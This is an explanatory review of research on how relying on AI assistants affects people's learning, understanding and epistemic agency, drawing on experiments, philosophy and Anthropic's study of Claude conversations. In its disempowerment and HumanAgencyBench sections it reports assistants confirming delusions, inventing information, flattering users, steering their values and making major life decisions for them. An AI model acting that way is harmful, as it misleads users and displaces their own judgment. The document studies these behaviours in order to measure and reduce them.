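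People who had used AI also skipped more problems, though the difference in the second experiment could be due to chance. Even if they would have solved every extra problem they skipped, skipping would account for only about half of the gap in each experiment. The rest must come from wrong answers. But wrong answers can also reflect low effort, and participants' pay did not depend on their answers. The session lasted only about 15 minutes, so it is more likely that people missed some practice, or found working alone tedious after getting instant answers, as Liu and colleagues suggest, than that they lost the ability to add fractions. The researchers tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days.

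In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and these people solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had mainly asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had access to the AI. Those who had access but didn't use it solved 89%. Shen and Tamkin found a similar pattern in much smaller groups of programmers, but in both studies people chose how to use the AI. In this experiment, the three groups' scores on the test beforehand did not differ significantly, so differences in ability are a less likely explanation, but differences in motivation could still explain the results.

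Two other papers from 2026 suggest the same. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, participants solved logic puzzles with optional AI help, and took tests without AI before and after. They asked for help more often when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once it was gone. *When the Scaffold Stays On* followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a website for practising competitive programming, from 2018 to 2025. Users whose practice records more strongly showed a pattern that the paper links to relying on AI tended to improve more slowly, but this was not true among users on the rosters of two major contests that prohibit AI. Perhaps people preparing for such contests use AI to practise more rather than to avoid practising, although the data can't show what caused the difference.

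AI help can also improve learning. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* reports an experiment in which 274 people solved mathematics problems with help written by ChatGPT, help written by human tutors, or no help. Learning gains were 17% with ChatGPT's help, not significantly different from the gains with the tutors' help, and 1.85% with no help. This conflicts less with the result from Turkey than it seems to, because the help consisted of prepared hints and worked solutions, so people could not ask a chatbot to take over. The comparison group also had no help, whereas the Turkish students had their textbooks and notes.

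Most of these experiments used models that are now outdated. A better model would make fewer of the errors that Bastani and colleagues found, but people who copied its answers would get no more practice. A meta-analysis of university students, *Exploring the effect of GenAI on learning outcomes in higher education*, found no significant difference in learning between studies that used older and newer versions of ChatGPT.

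### Illusions of understanding

If Ben knows that he doesn't understand the bakery decision, he can ask Anna before he rules on the next application. He is in more danger if he wrongly thinks he understands it. The anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist Molly Crockett raised the same worry about science in a 2024 *Nature* article, arguing that AI tools could lead scientists to produce more while understanding less, without noticing.

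Messeri and Crockett describe three illusions. In the illusion of explanatory depth, scientists mistake what an AI can predict or explain for something they understand themselves. In the illusion of exploratory breadth, they investigate only the questions that suit AI tools but believe they are covering every question worth asking. In the illusion of objectivity, they think an AI has no point of view, although it reflects its data and the choices of the people who made it. Messeri and Crockett argue that if many scientists use the same tools, a field may lose the variety of methods and viewpoints that would expose these mistakes.

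These experiments bear mainly on the first illusion, and their results conflict. The Turkish students with the plain chatbot learned less without realizing it, which fits the argument well. Ballotti's students and the programmers also learned less with AI, but they rated their own knowledge or learning lower. In the first law-school study by Fernandes and colleagues, working with GPT-4o did not raise people's estimates of what they could do without it. So AI help can produce an illusion of explanatory depth, but not always. A direct test would ask people to rate their understanding, explain the answer and then solve a changed problem, with and without AI.

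Participants in the experiments by Rathje and colleagues considered sycophantic chatbots unbiased, which is some evidence for the illusion of objectivity outside science. The closest parallel to the illusion of exploratory breadth is Batista and Griffiths's number game, in which some people saw only sequences that fitted their guess. But that illusion concerns which questions a whole field studies, and a game lasting a few minutes is weak evidence about that. None of these experiments involved scientists doing research, and testing the claim that a field could lose its variety would require following whole fields for years.

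### When it matters

People often act on things they don't understand. A patient takes an antibiotic without knowing how it kills bacteria, and a driver doesn't need to understand the brakes. Nobody could learn everything that modern life depends on, and trying would leave less time to become good at anything. Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position: AI as Part of Self*, point out that outside aids such as writing and calculation tools have often led people to reorganize their mental work and specialize, without any general decline. They see the danger in unstructured delegation, where people hand over evaluation itself and no new practice replaces it.

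This is a good argument against treating every loss of understanding as harm. If the programmers never use Trio again, those who had the AI write all the code made a sensible choice, because they finished about three and a half minutes sooner than people without AI and won't need the knowledge they missed.

But the argument works for the patient because other people understand the drug. Someone tested it, a doctor can recognize an allergic reaction, and a pharmacist can catch a wrong dose. At the bank, Ben is supposed to catch the errors. If he can't tell that the chatbot should have added the flood repair back, the café loses its loan and nobody notices the mistake. His approval also makes the process look safer than it is. As long as the bank relies on Ben to catch such errors, he needs to understand the decisions.

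Ben also needs to understand his decisions when the chatbot can't do the next part of the job for him. If the baker asks what she could change to get the loan, "The ratio was too low" doesn't help her. Anna can tell her that a long-term supply contract would count towards her profit and selling another van would not. Understanding is separate from autonomy, because Ben could make all his decisions freely and still be unable to give the baker this advice.

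Learners have the most to lose, because they often need one skill to acquire another. Liu and colleagues make this point about fractions, which a calculator can handle but which students need for algebra. A student who copies the answers saves time but may struggle later. An adult who already knows fractions loses little by using the calculator, though she may get slower without practice. These experiments provide little evidence about how quickly experienced people lose skills they already have. Liu and colleagues cite an observational study suggesting that doctors who perform colonoscopies may have lost skill after working with AI, but they describe such evidence as largely correlational.

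The programmers' times suggest that Anna's kind of understanding can take little extra time. If it took a lot, it might not be worth having for many decisions. Those who asked the AI only about concepts took 22 minutes, two and a half minutes longer than those who had it write everything, and scored 65% instead of 39%. Neither difference is precise, because each group had so few people. But someone who expects to face the same kind of problem again would need only a few more occasions to make up the extra minutes.

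## User agency: whose judgment the decision is

Anna understood why the bakery should not get its loan, but the chatbot had worked out the ratio and recommended refusal before she thought about it. A person can understand a decision and still have done little to reach it. Epistemic agency is how active a part a person takes in forming, checking and revising their own beliefs.

Kuhn, Gerjets and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Augmented Inquiry and Regulation in Hybrid Systems*, define epistemic agency as the capacity to start, monitor and check the processes that produce one's knowledge, and to take responsibility for them. They describe a graduate student who has an LLM draft the argument of a review article, refines the phrasing, and later struggles to defend it. She may still have the capacity to build an argument of her own, though she didn't use it for this article. A test without AI can show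 whether she has that capacity, but not whether she used it on a particular occasion.

Epistemic agency is also different from freedom of choice. Suppose a manager has an AI draft replies to 40 customer complaints and clicks "approve" on each after a glance. She could reject any of them, so she makes 40 free choices without judging a single complaint. Her junior colleague has to apply the refund policy to the letter, so he has no say in the outcome, but he may have thought hard about whether the policy is fair. A button that lets users overrule an AI protects their freedom, but it can't ensure that they exercise judgment.

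### The argument that AI advice erodes agency

People who worry about agency often have something like this argument in mind:

1. The user adopts the AI's conclusion.
2. She has not weighed the reasons for it.
3. A judgment that a person did not reach by weighing the reasons is not fully her own.

If all three claims are true of a decision, the judgment behind it is not fully the user's own.

The experiments on reliance leave little doubt that people often adopt an AI's conclusion, but they seldom show whether people weighed the reasons first.

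The third claim depends on which reasons count. The accountant has reasons for and against taking the job, such as the pay and the commute. She may also have reasons to trust the chatbot, which was perhaps right about her pension last year. If she weighs only her reasons for trusting it, she has made her own judgment about the chatbot but not about the job.

Even if the judgment is not fully hers, whether AI has eroded her agency depends on what she would have done without it. If she would have asked her brother-in-law and done whatever he said, the chatbot has replaced his judgment rather than hers.

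### A patient, an apology and an audit

Suppose a patient with high blood pressure takes the drug her doctor prescribes. She has not compared the evidence on different drugs, so the judgment that this one is best is not her own. She loses little, because she could not have compared it well. She has also made judgments that matter more to her, including that the doctor is competent and that she would rather put up with a cough than risk a stroke.

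*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) uses the doctor-patient relationship to explain why deference is not harmful in itself. A doctor controls which drugs a patient can get and shapes what she knows about her own health, which creates the potential for disempowerment. Whether the patient is actually disempowered depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers her best interests. Doctors receive ethical training partly for this reason, and respect for patients' autonomy is a central principle of medical ethics. Someone who takes advice from a chatbot has fewer of these protections, so she has more need to judge the adviser herself.

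Suppose a man quarrels with his partner, asks a chatbot to write an apology, and sends it unchanged. No expert knows better than he does whether he is sorry, and his partner will read the message as evidence of what he thinks. If he never considered what he was sorry for, something is missing even if the message is well written and his partner forgives him. Sharma and colleagues describe about 50 conversations in which people had sent messages that an AI drafted or coached, often to partners or relatives, and frequently regretted it. The researchers give "it wasn't me" as an example of what these people said.

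Help with wording doesn't always have this effect. The man may know that he wants to apologise for missing dinner but not for leaving early the next day. If he reads the draft with that in mind and deletes a sentence that apologises for both, he has made the judgment himself, even though the AI wrote most of the message.

The third case is an expert who delegates a check. The accountant asks an AI whether 600 invoices match a client's ledger. As when she used a calculator to cost her commute, she keeps charge of the judgment. Kuhn and colleagues call this outsourcing and consider it generally unproblematic. (They reserve the term "cognitive offloading" for handing over the reasoning itself.)

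But suppose she asks the AI whether the accounts as a whole give a fair picture of the company, and signs them because it answers yes. Banks and investors rely on her signature because they assume that an accountant has judged the accounts. They have lost that safeguard, even if the AI is right and she is happy with the arrangement.

So the argument is weak for the patient, who could not have weighed the evidence well and still makes the judgments that depend on her values. It is much stronger when the decision depends on what the person herself thinks or feels, or when other people rely on her to weigh the evidence herself.

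### Letting a verdict replace one's own reasons

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz went further in defending deference. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), he argued that an authority is normally legitimate if people are likely to act better on the reasons that apply to them by following its directives than by weighing those reasons themselves. Its directives should then replace some of those reasons instead of being added to them.

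One argument for preemption is that it avoids counting the same reason twice. Suppose a surgeon scores the benefits of an operation at +5 and the risk to the patient's heart at −3, and recommends the operation because the total is +2. The patient accepts that total but subtracts another 3 because she is worried about her heart. She gets −1 and refuses, although the surgeon had already counted that risk.

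The argument covers only reasons that the adviser has considered. If the patient is worried about who will look after her husband while she recovers, and the surgeon doesn't know she has a husband, she should add that reason herself. Chatbot users are often in this position, because a chatbot may have a lot of information about jobs in general but only what the accountant has typed about her own life.

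In *Epistemic Authority* (2012), Linda Zagzebski applied preemption to beliefs. She argues that if a person conscientiously judges that she is more likely to reach the truth by adopting an authority's belief than by working it out herself, that belief should replace her own reasons. Zagzebski considers this compatible with governing oneself, because the person uses her own judgment to decide whom to trust. On this view, the third claim in the argument against AI advice is false, or at least too simple, because a judgment can be a person's own even when she has weighed only the case for trusting its source.

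This defence applies to fewer users than the argument from an adviser's accuracy. A chatbot may be more accurate than the accountant, but Zagzebski also requires her to have judged conscientiously that it is. In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, people without feedback relied on an assistant about as much after four wrong answers as after four right ones. They had not judged the assistant on its record, though they may have had other grounds for trusting it.

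Raz added the condition that authority is legitimate only where acting on the right reasons is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing a blood-pressure drug meets this condition, apologizing to one's partner probably doesn't, and people disagree about changing careers.

The philosopher Jennifer Lackey objects that preemption leaves people defenceless against an authority that goes badly wrong. If an expert's verdict has replaced all of a person's own reasons, she has no basis for noticing that the verdict is outrageous. Lackey proposes that we treat experts as advisers, whose opinions are strong evidence that we weigh with the rest. Christoph Jäger objects on different grounds. He argues that a good epistemic authority should help people understand a subject, and that people are less likely to understand it if they set their own reasons aside.

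Defenders of preemption can reply to Lackey that an absurd verdict is a reason to stop trusting the authority. But a person can recognise absurdity only if she has kept some views of her own on the subject, so the reply seems to concede an important part of the objection. She can let the authority's verdict settle what she does, but she needs to keep her own reasons to notice when it is absurd. If the chatbot recommends that the accountant resign before she has a written offer, she should be able to see that something is wrong, however good its record is.

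### The chatbot as part of the user's mind

Another reply is that people who use AI have not handed over their judgment, because the tool has become part of how they think. This reply draws on *The Extended Mind* (1998), in which the philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers imagine Otto, a man with Alzheimer's disease who writes everything he needs to remember in a notebook and looks up a museum's address there when he wants to visit. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for other people, so its contents are among his beliefs. If a chatbot can be part of a person's mind in the same way, a judgment she makes with it is still her own.

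Otto always has his notebook with him, can consult it easily, and automatically trusts what it contains. Many people rely on a chatbot in a similar way. But Otto's entries are also in the notebook because he had already accepted them. Clark and Chalmers were not certain that this last condition is necessary, but it is a large difference between the notebook and a chatbot. When the chatbot produced the claim that the accountant should change jobs, she had not already accepted it. If she trusts that claim as automatically as Otto trusts an address, she has done what Shaw and Nave call cognitive surrender.

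In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) answer Quattrociocchi and colleagues, who warn that an LLM's fluent text can give people the feeling of knowing something without the work of judging it. Cabitza and Colombo accept the warning but object to comparing a model on its own with a person supported by a whole society. People have always depended on testimony, instruments, archives and one another's criticism. Telescopes and databases contribute to knowledge without perceiving or remembering anything, because people have procedures for checking and using their results. Cabitza and Colombo therefore ask which operation people have delegated, under what constraints, and who still checks the result, makes the decision and takes responsibility.

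This seems a better guide than asking where the mind ends. Kuhn and colleagues cite a standard example of thinking spread across people and tools, the ship's navigation team described by the anthropologist Edwin Hutchins. No crew member knows the ship's position without the charts, the instruments and the others. The crew depends on the charts without losing its agency to them, and its members can compare readings and catch one another's mistakes. The accountant who signs after one question to a chatbot is also part of a larger system, but nobody in that system is checking the answer.

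### What Claude users hand over

Sharma and colleagues looked for loss of agency in ordinary use by analysing 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, between 12 and 19 December 2025. They call a person situationally disempowered to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments do not reflect her own values, or her actions do not fit those values.

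They illustrate this with someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An AI might convince her that the forest is degraded scrubland. It might pressure her, without her noticing, into ranking economic needs above nature. Or she might ask it to write her public comment, then submit a comment that misstates her position.

Since a transcript rarely reveals a person's real values, the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment.

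| | Disempowerment | Potential for it in a conversation | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | Her picture of reality is inaccurate | The AI could distort that picture | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Value judgments | They do not reflect her own values | She delegates moral judgments to the AI | She does so systematically |
| Actions | They do not fit her values | She delegates decisions or actions that depend on her values | She does so for many decisions in different parts of her life |

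For value judgments and actions, the measure of disempowerment potential tracks delegation, so it is closer to a measure of epistemic agency than of harm. A user who asks Claude whether she treated her sister fairly, and gets the verdict she would have reached after long reflection, has delegated a judgment without being disempowered in the researchers' sense. The researchers say that deference is not inherently a problem, and that losing a skill is a problem only if a person needs it to see the world accurately or to act on her values. Their example of a harmless loss is the ability to navigate by the stars when one has GPS.

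#### How the researchers classified conversations

To protect privacy, the researchers had AI models read the conversations. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, screened out those with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, and passed on about 110,000. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the potential for each kind of disempowerment in each conversation as none, mild, moderate or severe. It also rated four conditions that might make disempowerment more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability, such as a mental health crisis.

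The researchers checked Opus's ratings against 350 ratings that one person made of 50 conversations. Opus gave the same rating 74% of the time and came within one level 96% of the time. The second figure is weaker evidence of agreement, because on a four-level scale a model that rated everything "mild" would be within one level on every conversation except those the person had rated "severe".

Estimates of rare events are also sensitive to small errors. Opus found severe potential for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of all conversations, or about 1,140. If it had wrongly given that rating to one in 150 of the conversations that passed the screening, those errors would make up nearly two-thirds of the 1,140. A check on 50 conversations can't rule out an error rate that low. The count probably also misses some cases, because the screening removed about 12% of the conversations that the full procedure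 would have flagged as moderate or severe. Sharma and colleagues accept that their figures are not precise estimates.

#### What they found

Severe potential for distorted value judgments and actions was rarer than for distorted beliefs, but each of the two occurred in more than one in 10,000 conversations. Severe vulnerability was more common, at about one in 300. At the rate for distorted beliefs, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have 76,000 severe cases a day, though other chatbots and their users may differ.

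The risk depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one kind. The share was about 5% for health and wellness, about 5% for society and culture, and below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of use. An overall average is therefore a poor guide to the risk for someone who mostly asks for personal advice.

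In summaries of the flagged conversations, users usually handed over their judgment actively, asking "what should I say" or "am I wrong", and they seldom objected to the reply. One group had Claude write romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, with emojis and instructions such as to wait three or four hours before sending. They seemed to use the text with little or no change and came back for the next message. This is about the strongest evidence a transcript can provide that someone has stopped weighing the reasons, but it doesn't show what the person thought about before sending the message or whether they edited it elsewhere.

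The researchers also looked for signs that disempowerment had actually occurred, such as regret or actions based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no cases of distorted value judgments. They think the true rates are probably higher, since people may never notice that something is wrong or may not return to tell the chatbot. But the rates could also be too high, because a model inferred these outcomes from transcripts and the researchers had only a handful of confirmed examples to check it against.

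#### The trend and the approval ratings

To study change over time, the researchers used more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. It rose partly because more of the conversations concerned high-risk subjects, but it also rose within those subjects.

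The rise came at about the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it was gradual, and the researchers don't attribute it to any one cause. People may have become more comfortable confiding in Claude. Or, as the models improved, fewer people may have sent a thumbs down about simple failures, which would make personal conversations a larger share of rated conversations. In that case the trend could appear even if ordinary use hadn't changed.

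Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment. This was true of all three kinds and across subjects, so the higher ratings aren't just a result of people rating personal conversations more generously than failed code. Approval was also above average where there were signs that people had actually come to hold distorted beliefs. It was well below average where there were signs of distorted value judgments or actions, but we would expect low ratings there because regret was one of the signs used to identify those cases.

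Approval ratings can't show whether users were wrong to be pleased. Sharma and colleagues suggest that short-term satisfaction may conflict with people's long-term interests, or that people may have a robust desire to defer. Some users may also have good reason to be pleased, such as a man who can't find the words for an apology and is grateful when an AI writes one for him.

Training models on such ratings may encourage delegation. The researchers tested this with a preference model (also called a reward model) on 360 artificial prompts designed to get Claude to take over. When they chose the reply that the preference model scored highest from up to 32 candidates, the share of disempowering replies changed little, so this preference model didn't strongly encourage delegation, but it didn't prevent it either.

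Two of the four researchers, including the one who designed and ran the analysis, worked at Anthropic, and Anthropic's models rated conversations with Anthropic's product. Outsiders don't have access to the conversations, so they could not have done the study and can't check it. The researchers published their rating instructions, which others could apply to different chatbots. The results are unflattering to the company, which makes deliberate bias less likely but doesn't show that the ratings are right.

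### What following advice reveals about agency

In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested whether people act on personal advice from a chatbot. They recruited 2,302 people, broadly representative of UK adults, to talk with GPT-4o for 20 minutes. They randomly assigned most of them to discuss a problem with their health, career or relationships, and a comparison group to discuss a hobby or interest. About 95% returned two to three weeks later and reported whether they had followed the advice.

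Of those who had discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the advice, compared with 59.5% of those who had discussed a hobby. The figure rose from 73.6% to 77.7% when the chatbot had personal details about the participant. The researchers found that people were not clearly less likely to follow advice when the stakes were higher. Even among people with the most severe problems, 62% said they had followed it.

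The 75% of participants who reported following the chatbot's advice did not necessarily let it decide for them. Suppose the chatbot tells two people to ask their managers about promotion. One had been meaning to ask for months, and the other asks only because the chatbot suggested it. Both will report that they followed the advice. If half of the participants would have taken the recommended step anyway, the advice changed what only about a quarter of participants did. The trial has no estimate of how many would have acted anyway, because it did not record what participants intended to do before the conversation.

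Even if the advice changed what someone did, she may have weighed it first. If people followed advice mostly out of passivity, we would expect more engaged participants to follow it less. The researchers measured engagement by combining how many messages people sent, how many questions they asked and how often they objected, and they found no evidence of a link between engagement and following advice. This is the most relevant evidence, but it isn't conclusive, since people who ask more questions may also get advice that suits them better.

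The high figure is also less alarming because most of the hobby group followed the chatbot's suggestions too, and few people would say that someone loses her agency by trying a new board game on a chatbot's advice. The trial had no human advisers, so it can't show whether people would have followed a friend's advice less often.

Luettgau and colleagues are more worried that people did not become more cautious as the stakes rose. That would be a reason for concern if the advice had been poor, but the researchers used a second model to filter out harmful advice, and they estimate that less than 1% of participants would have received any without the filter. Participants also mostly discussed fairly low-stakes problems, so the trial provides little evidence about decisions such as leaving a marriage. To find out whether people weigh advice, researchers would have to vary its quality and see whether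 people follow the good advice more often than the bad.

#### No lasting gain in well-being

Advice about personal problems did not improve well-being more than a chat about hobbies did. Right after the conversation, the personal-problem group scored slightly lower than the hobby group on a combined measure of well-being, and by the follow-up the difference had disappeared. People who followed the advice reported larger gains than people who did not, but this was equally true of advice about hobbies. Perhaps people who are ready to make changes both follow advice and feel better.

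Since everyone talked with a chatbot, the trial can't show whether advice from an AI is better than no conversation. Two or three weeks is also a short time to benefit from career advice. And well-being is a poor guide to agency, because the accountant might be happier in a job a chatbot chose for her, or regret one she chose after careful thought.

The results are based on people's own reports of what they did after a single session with one model. Some may have thought the researchers hoped to hear that they had followed the advice and answered accordingly, though this would probably have affected both groups.

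### Grading the assistant

Another approach is to test how chatbots behave towards users. In *HumanAgencyBench*, Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues (2025) define human agency as the capacity to willfully shape one's future by taking action in one's environment. This is broader than epistemic agency because it covers what people do as well as what they believe. The researchers chose six behaviours by which an assistant might support human agency and tested 25 models on 500 simulated messages for each behaviour.

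| Behaviour | What the simulated user does | What costs the assistant points | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask Clarifying Questions | Asks a question but leaves out crucial information | Answering without asking for it | 24.2% |
| Avoid Value Manipulation | Puts an odd value, such as a love of palindromes, ahead of a benefit such as money | Steering the user towards the usual benefit | 42.1% |
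| Correct Misinformation | Sends a paragraph that contains one false claim | Failing to correct it | 39.6% |
| Defer Important Decisions | Asks the assistant to make a major life decision and promises to act on it | Making the decision | 39.2% |
| Encourage Learning | Asks for guidance without the answer | Giving the answer | 33.5% |
| Maintain Social Boundaries | Asks the assistant to be, for example, a boyfriend or financial adviser | Agreeing | 33.0% |

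GPT-4.1 wrote 3,000 candidate messages for each behaviour and rated their quality, and the researchers used a clustering method to pick a varied set of 500 from the best 2,000. OpenAI's o3 then graded the replies. Each reply starts with 10 points and loses points for each listed fault. In one test, a student asks why a measure of fit gets worse as she adds variables to a statistical model, and wants help working out the reason without being told. Claude 3 Haiku explained it outright and scored 0, because its faults were worth 18 points. Claude 3.5 Sonnet suggested that she add some random variables and watch what happens, and scored 10.

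The researchers also asked 468 people to judge 900 of the replies. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement between o3 and the average human score was 0.58, while agreement between each person and the average of the others was only 0.32. So o3 was a reasonable stand-in for the average rater, but the raters often disagreed about which replies had the faults. o3 was also one of the assistants tested, but it is unlikely to have greatly favoured its own replies, because three other models ranked the assistants in nearly the same order.

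#### Results by developer

A single average for "agency support" would hide how much each developer's scores vary between behaviours. Anthropic's models scored highest overall but lowest on avoiding value manipulation, at 25.1%, compared with 56.2% for Meta's. Average scores for deferring important decisions ranged from 59.5% for Anthropic to 17.8% for xAI. When asked to make such a decision, models typically expressed some hesitation and then recommended a course of action anyway. xAI's models did well on the behaviours that mostly involve going along with the user and worst on the two that most require resisting a request.

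Newer models were not consistently better. The latest ones asked clarifying questions far more often than most of their predecessors, but on maintaining social boundaries, Claude 3.5 models scored around 90% and Claude 4 models only 12% to 24%. Results changed so much between generations that these, which include nothing newer than GPT-5 and its contemporaries, are a poor guide to how current assistants behave.

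#### Conduct or agency?

HumanAgencyBench measures what an assistant does in a single reply. No real user takes part, so it can't measure anyone's agency. Sturgeon and colleagues describe it as a diagnostic tool for assistants' behaviour and advise against treating it as an objective measure of agency or a score to maximise.

A chatbot could even score well while leaving some users with less agency. Suppose the accountant asks the chatbot to decide about the job for her because she wants a definite recommendation to argue against. If it declines, it scores well but gives her less to reason about. A user who doesn't want to make the decision may respond to a refusal by asking another chatbot or tossing a coin. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge a similar problem with clarifying questions, since an experienced user may prefer an immediate answer that makes some assumptions.

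The researchers explicitly link only the misinformation test to epistemic agency, because a user with false information may act against her own goals. But correcting a false belief does not necessarily give her a larger part in forming the true one. If the accountant believes her notice period is one month and the chatbot tells her it is two, she may replace one unexamined belief with another. Her new belief is accurate, which is a gain, but she takes a more active part only if the correction leads her to look at the contract.

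Encouraging learning is closer to epistemic agency, because the assistant leaves some of the reasoning to the user. But the simulated user in these tests has asked for that, so an assistant that gives away the answer is also failing to follow instructions. The scores don't show what assistants do for the many people who just ask for the answer. They also don't show whether a guiding question makes a real student think or only ask again. Sturgeon and colleagues suggest randomized trials in education to find out how such behaviour affects users.

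## Forms of advice that keep the user reasoning

An assistant can leave some of the reasoning to the user without refusing to help. Suppose Ben, the loan officer who didn't understand the bakery decision, now has to decide on the café. Its reported profit of £48,000 is 1.2 times its yearly repayments of £40,000, and the bank requires 1.25. Adding back the one-off £12,000 flood repair raises the ratio to 1.5, so Ben should approve the loan. But the chatbot's calculation leaves out the repair, so its answer is to refuse.

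| Form of help | What Ben sees | What is left for him to do |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation alone | "Refuse" | Decide whether to trust it, or work through the whole application to check it |
| Recommendation with an explanation | "Refuse, because 48,000 / 40,000 is 1.2, which is below 1.25" | Check the reason and notice what it leaves out |
| Evidence for and against each option | "For refusing: the reported profit gives 1.2. For approving: that profit is after a £12,000 flood repair" | Weigh the evidence and reach a verdict |
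| Questions | "Does the profit include any income or cost that won't recur?" | Find the answer in the accounts and draw the conclusion |
| Advice after his own answer | An empty form, then "Refuse" | Solve the whole problem, then compare the two answers |

The evidence and the question would both lead Ben to the repair, but a chatbot that misses the repair when making a recommendation may also miss it when listing evidence or writing questions. Having Ben answer first avoids this problem but depends on his own ability. He used the reported profit for the garage, so he would probably do the same here, get 1.2, and take the chatbot's "Refuse" as confirmation.

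### Why an explanation may not expose a mistake

Explanations could help people catch an AI's mistakes, since a bad reason should reveal a bad answer. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading* (2020) reports an experiment in which people who saw explanations with an AI's recommendations trusted the AI more and got 74% of the answers right, compared with 68% for people who saw only the recommendations. But if an AI is usually right, anything that makes people trust it more will raise their accuracy, even if nobody reads the explanations. To find out whether explanations help people catch mistakes, researchers have to look separately at the questions the AI gets wrong.

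*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) tested explanations written by LLMs, but the judges were also LLMs. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 explained forecasts of a household's weekly electricity use, then judged the forecasts with and without the explanations. In four tasks, the explanations did not significantly improve the judges' accuracy. In one of these tasks, explanations written for a different week raised the judges' confidence almost as much as the correct ones did, although the increase just missed statistical significance. In a fifth task, the researchers corrupted some of the data behind the forecasts. Explanations halved the share of the resulting forecasts that the judges recognised as unreliable, from 30% to 15%. The researchers suspect that the explanations would mislead people even more, but they did not test this on people.

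Some evidence from people is similar. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations made people follow the AI more often, mainly when it was wrong, and participants' accuracy hardly changed. The difference between right and wrong advice came from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

### When checking costs less than solving

People may have good reason not to study an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking an AI against the benefit. In a simplified form, and assuming that a check always finds the mistake, checking is worthwhile when

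chance that the advice is wrong × value of catching the mistake > cost of checking

If the AI is wrong 20% of the time and catching a mistake is worth 50 cents, a check is worth up to 10 cents of effort. An explanation helps if it brings the effort of checking below that, but not if reading it takes as much effort as solving the problem.

The researchers tested this in five studies with 731 people, who had to find which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw its route highlighted on the maze, and whenever the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall. On small and medium mazes, the highlighting had no clear effect on how often people accepted a wrong exit. On the largest mazes, which took much more work to solve than tracing the highlighted route did, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong exits. Their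 overall accuracy was also higher, so they probably did not start rejecting much correct advice.

Written directions such as "left, up, right" were no better than a recommendation alone, since people had to trace them through the maze step by step. In a small follow-up, the highlighted route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong exit.

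Every wrong route in these mazes had a visible fault, but a chatbot's explanation can mislead without having a visible fault. Ben can check in seconds that 48,000 / 40,000 is 1.2, and the correct arithmetic will reassure him. A quick check helps only if it can reveal the mistake. "Refuse, because regular profit is £48,000, with no one-off costs" would be a better explanation, even though it is just as wrong, because Ben could check the claim about one-off costs against the accounts.

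### Explanations, sources and contradictions

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) asked 308 people difficult yes-or-no questions, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each person answered eight questions with access to prepared replies from a fictional LLM, half of which were wrong. Some replies included an explanation, links to three sources, or both. The last row of the table is calculated from the first two.

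| Share of questions answered correctly | Answer only | With explanation | With sources | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM right | 67.2% | 78.2% | 73.4% | 79.9% |
| LLM wrong | 21.8% | 17.2% | 31.8% | 23.1% |
| If the LLM were right 80% of the time | 58% | 66% | 65% | 69% |

Explanations made people follow the LLM more often whether it was right or wrong. Sources helped people accept right answers and reject wrong ones. Sources alone protected people best against wrong answers, but persuaded them of right ones less than explanations did. The two columns imply that sources alone lead to higher accuracy than explanations alone if the LLM is right less than about 75% of the time. If the LLM is right more often than that, explanations alone lead to higher accuracy than sources alone, and explanations with sources do better still.

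The sources were real and mostly accurate, which isn't always true of a chatbot's sources, but 189 of the 308 people never opened one. When the LLM was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't open them. Those who opened sources may have been more careful anyway, and they still got most of these questions wrong. Having sources also raised people's confidence in their answers when the LLM was wrong, from 4.92 to 5.43 on a seven-point scale, so links can make people more confident even if they never open them.

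Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One explanation had more than two-thirds of South Americans living in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and about 430 million for the continent, which is roughly half. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations, compared with 83.3% of those with consistent ones, though those three questions may have been easier to get right for other reasons. The researchers suggest that chatbots could highlight their own contradictions, but none of the explanations for right answers contained one, so we don't know whether a contradiction would also lead people to reject a right answer.

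Explanations can also help people accept right advice and correct wrong advice. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, gave people law-school logic problems with advice from ChatGPT that was right 60% of the time. When the advice was right, people accepted it 89.2% of the time with an LLM's explanation and 62.5% of the time with only the answer. When it was wrong, they found the right answer 47.5% of the time with the explanation and 27.5% without it. With explanations, people were right 72.5% of the time overall, compared with 60% for the AI.

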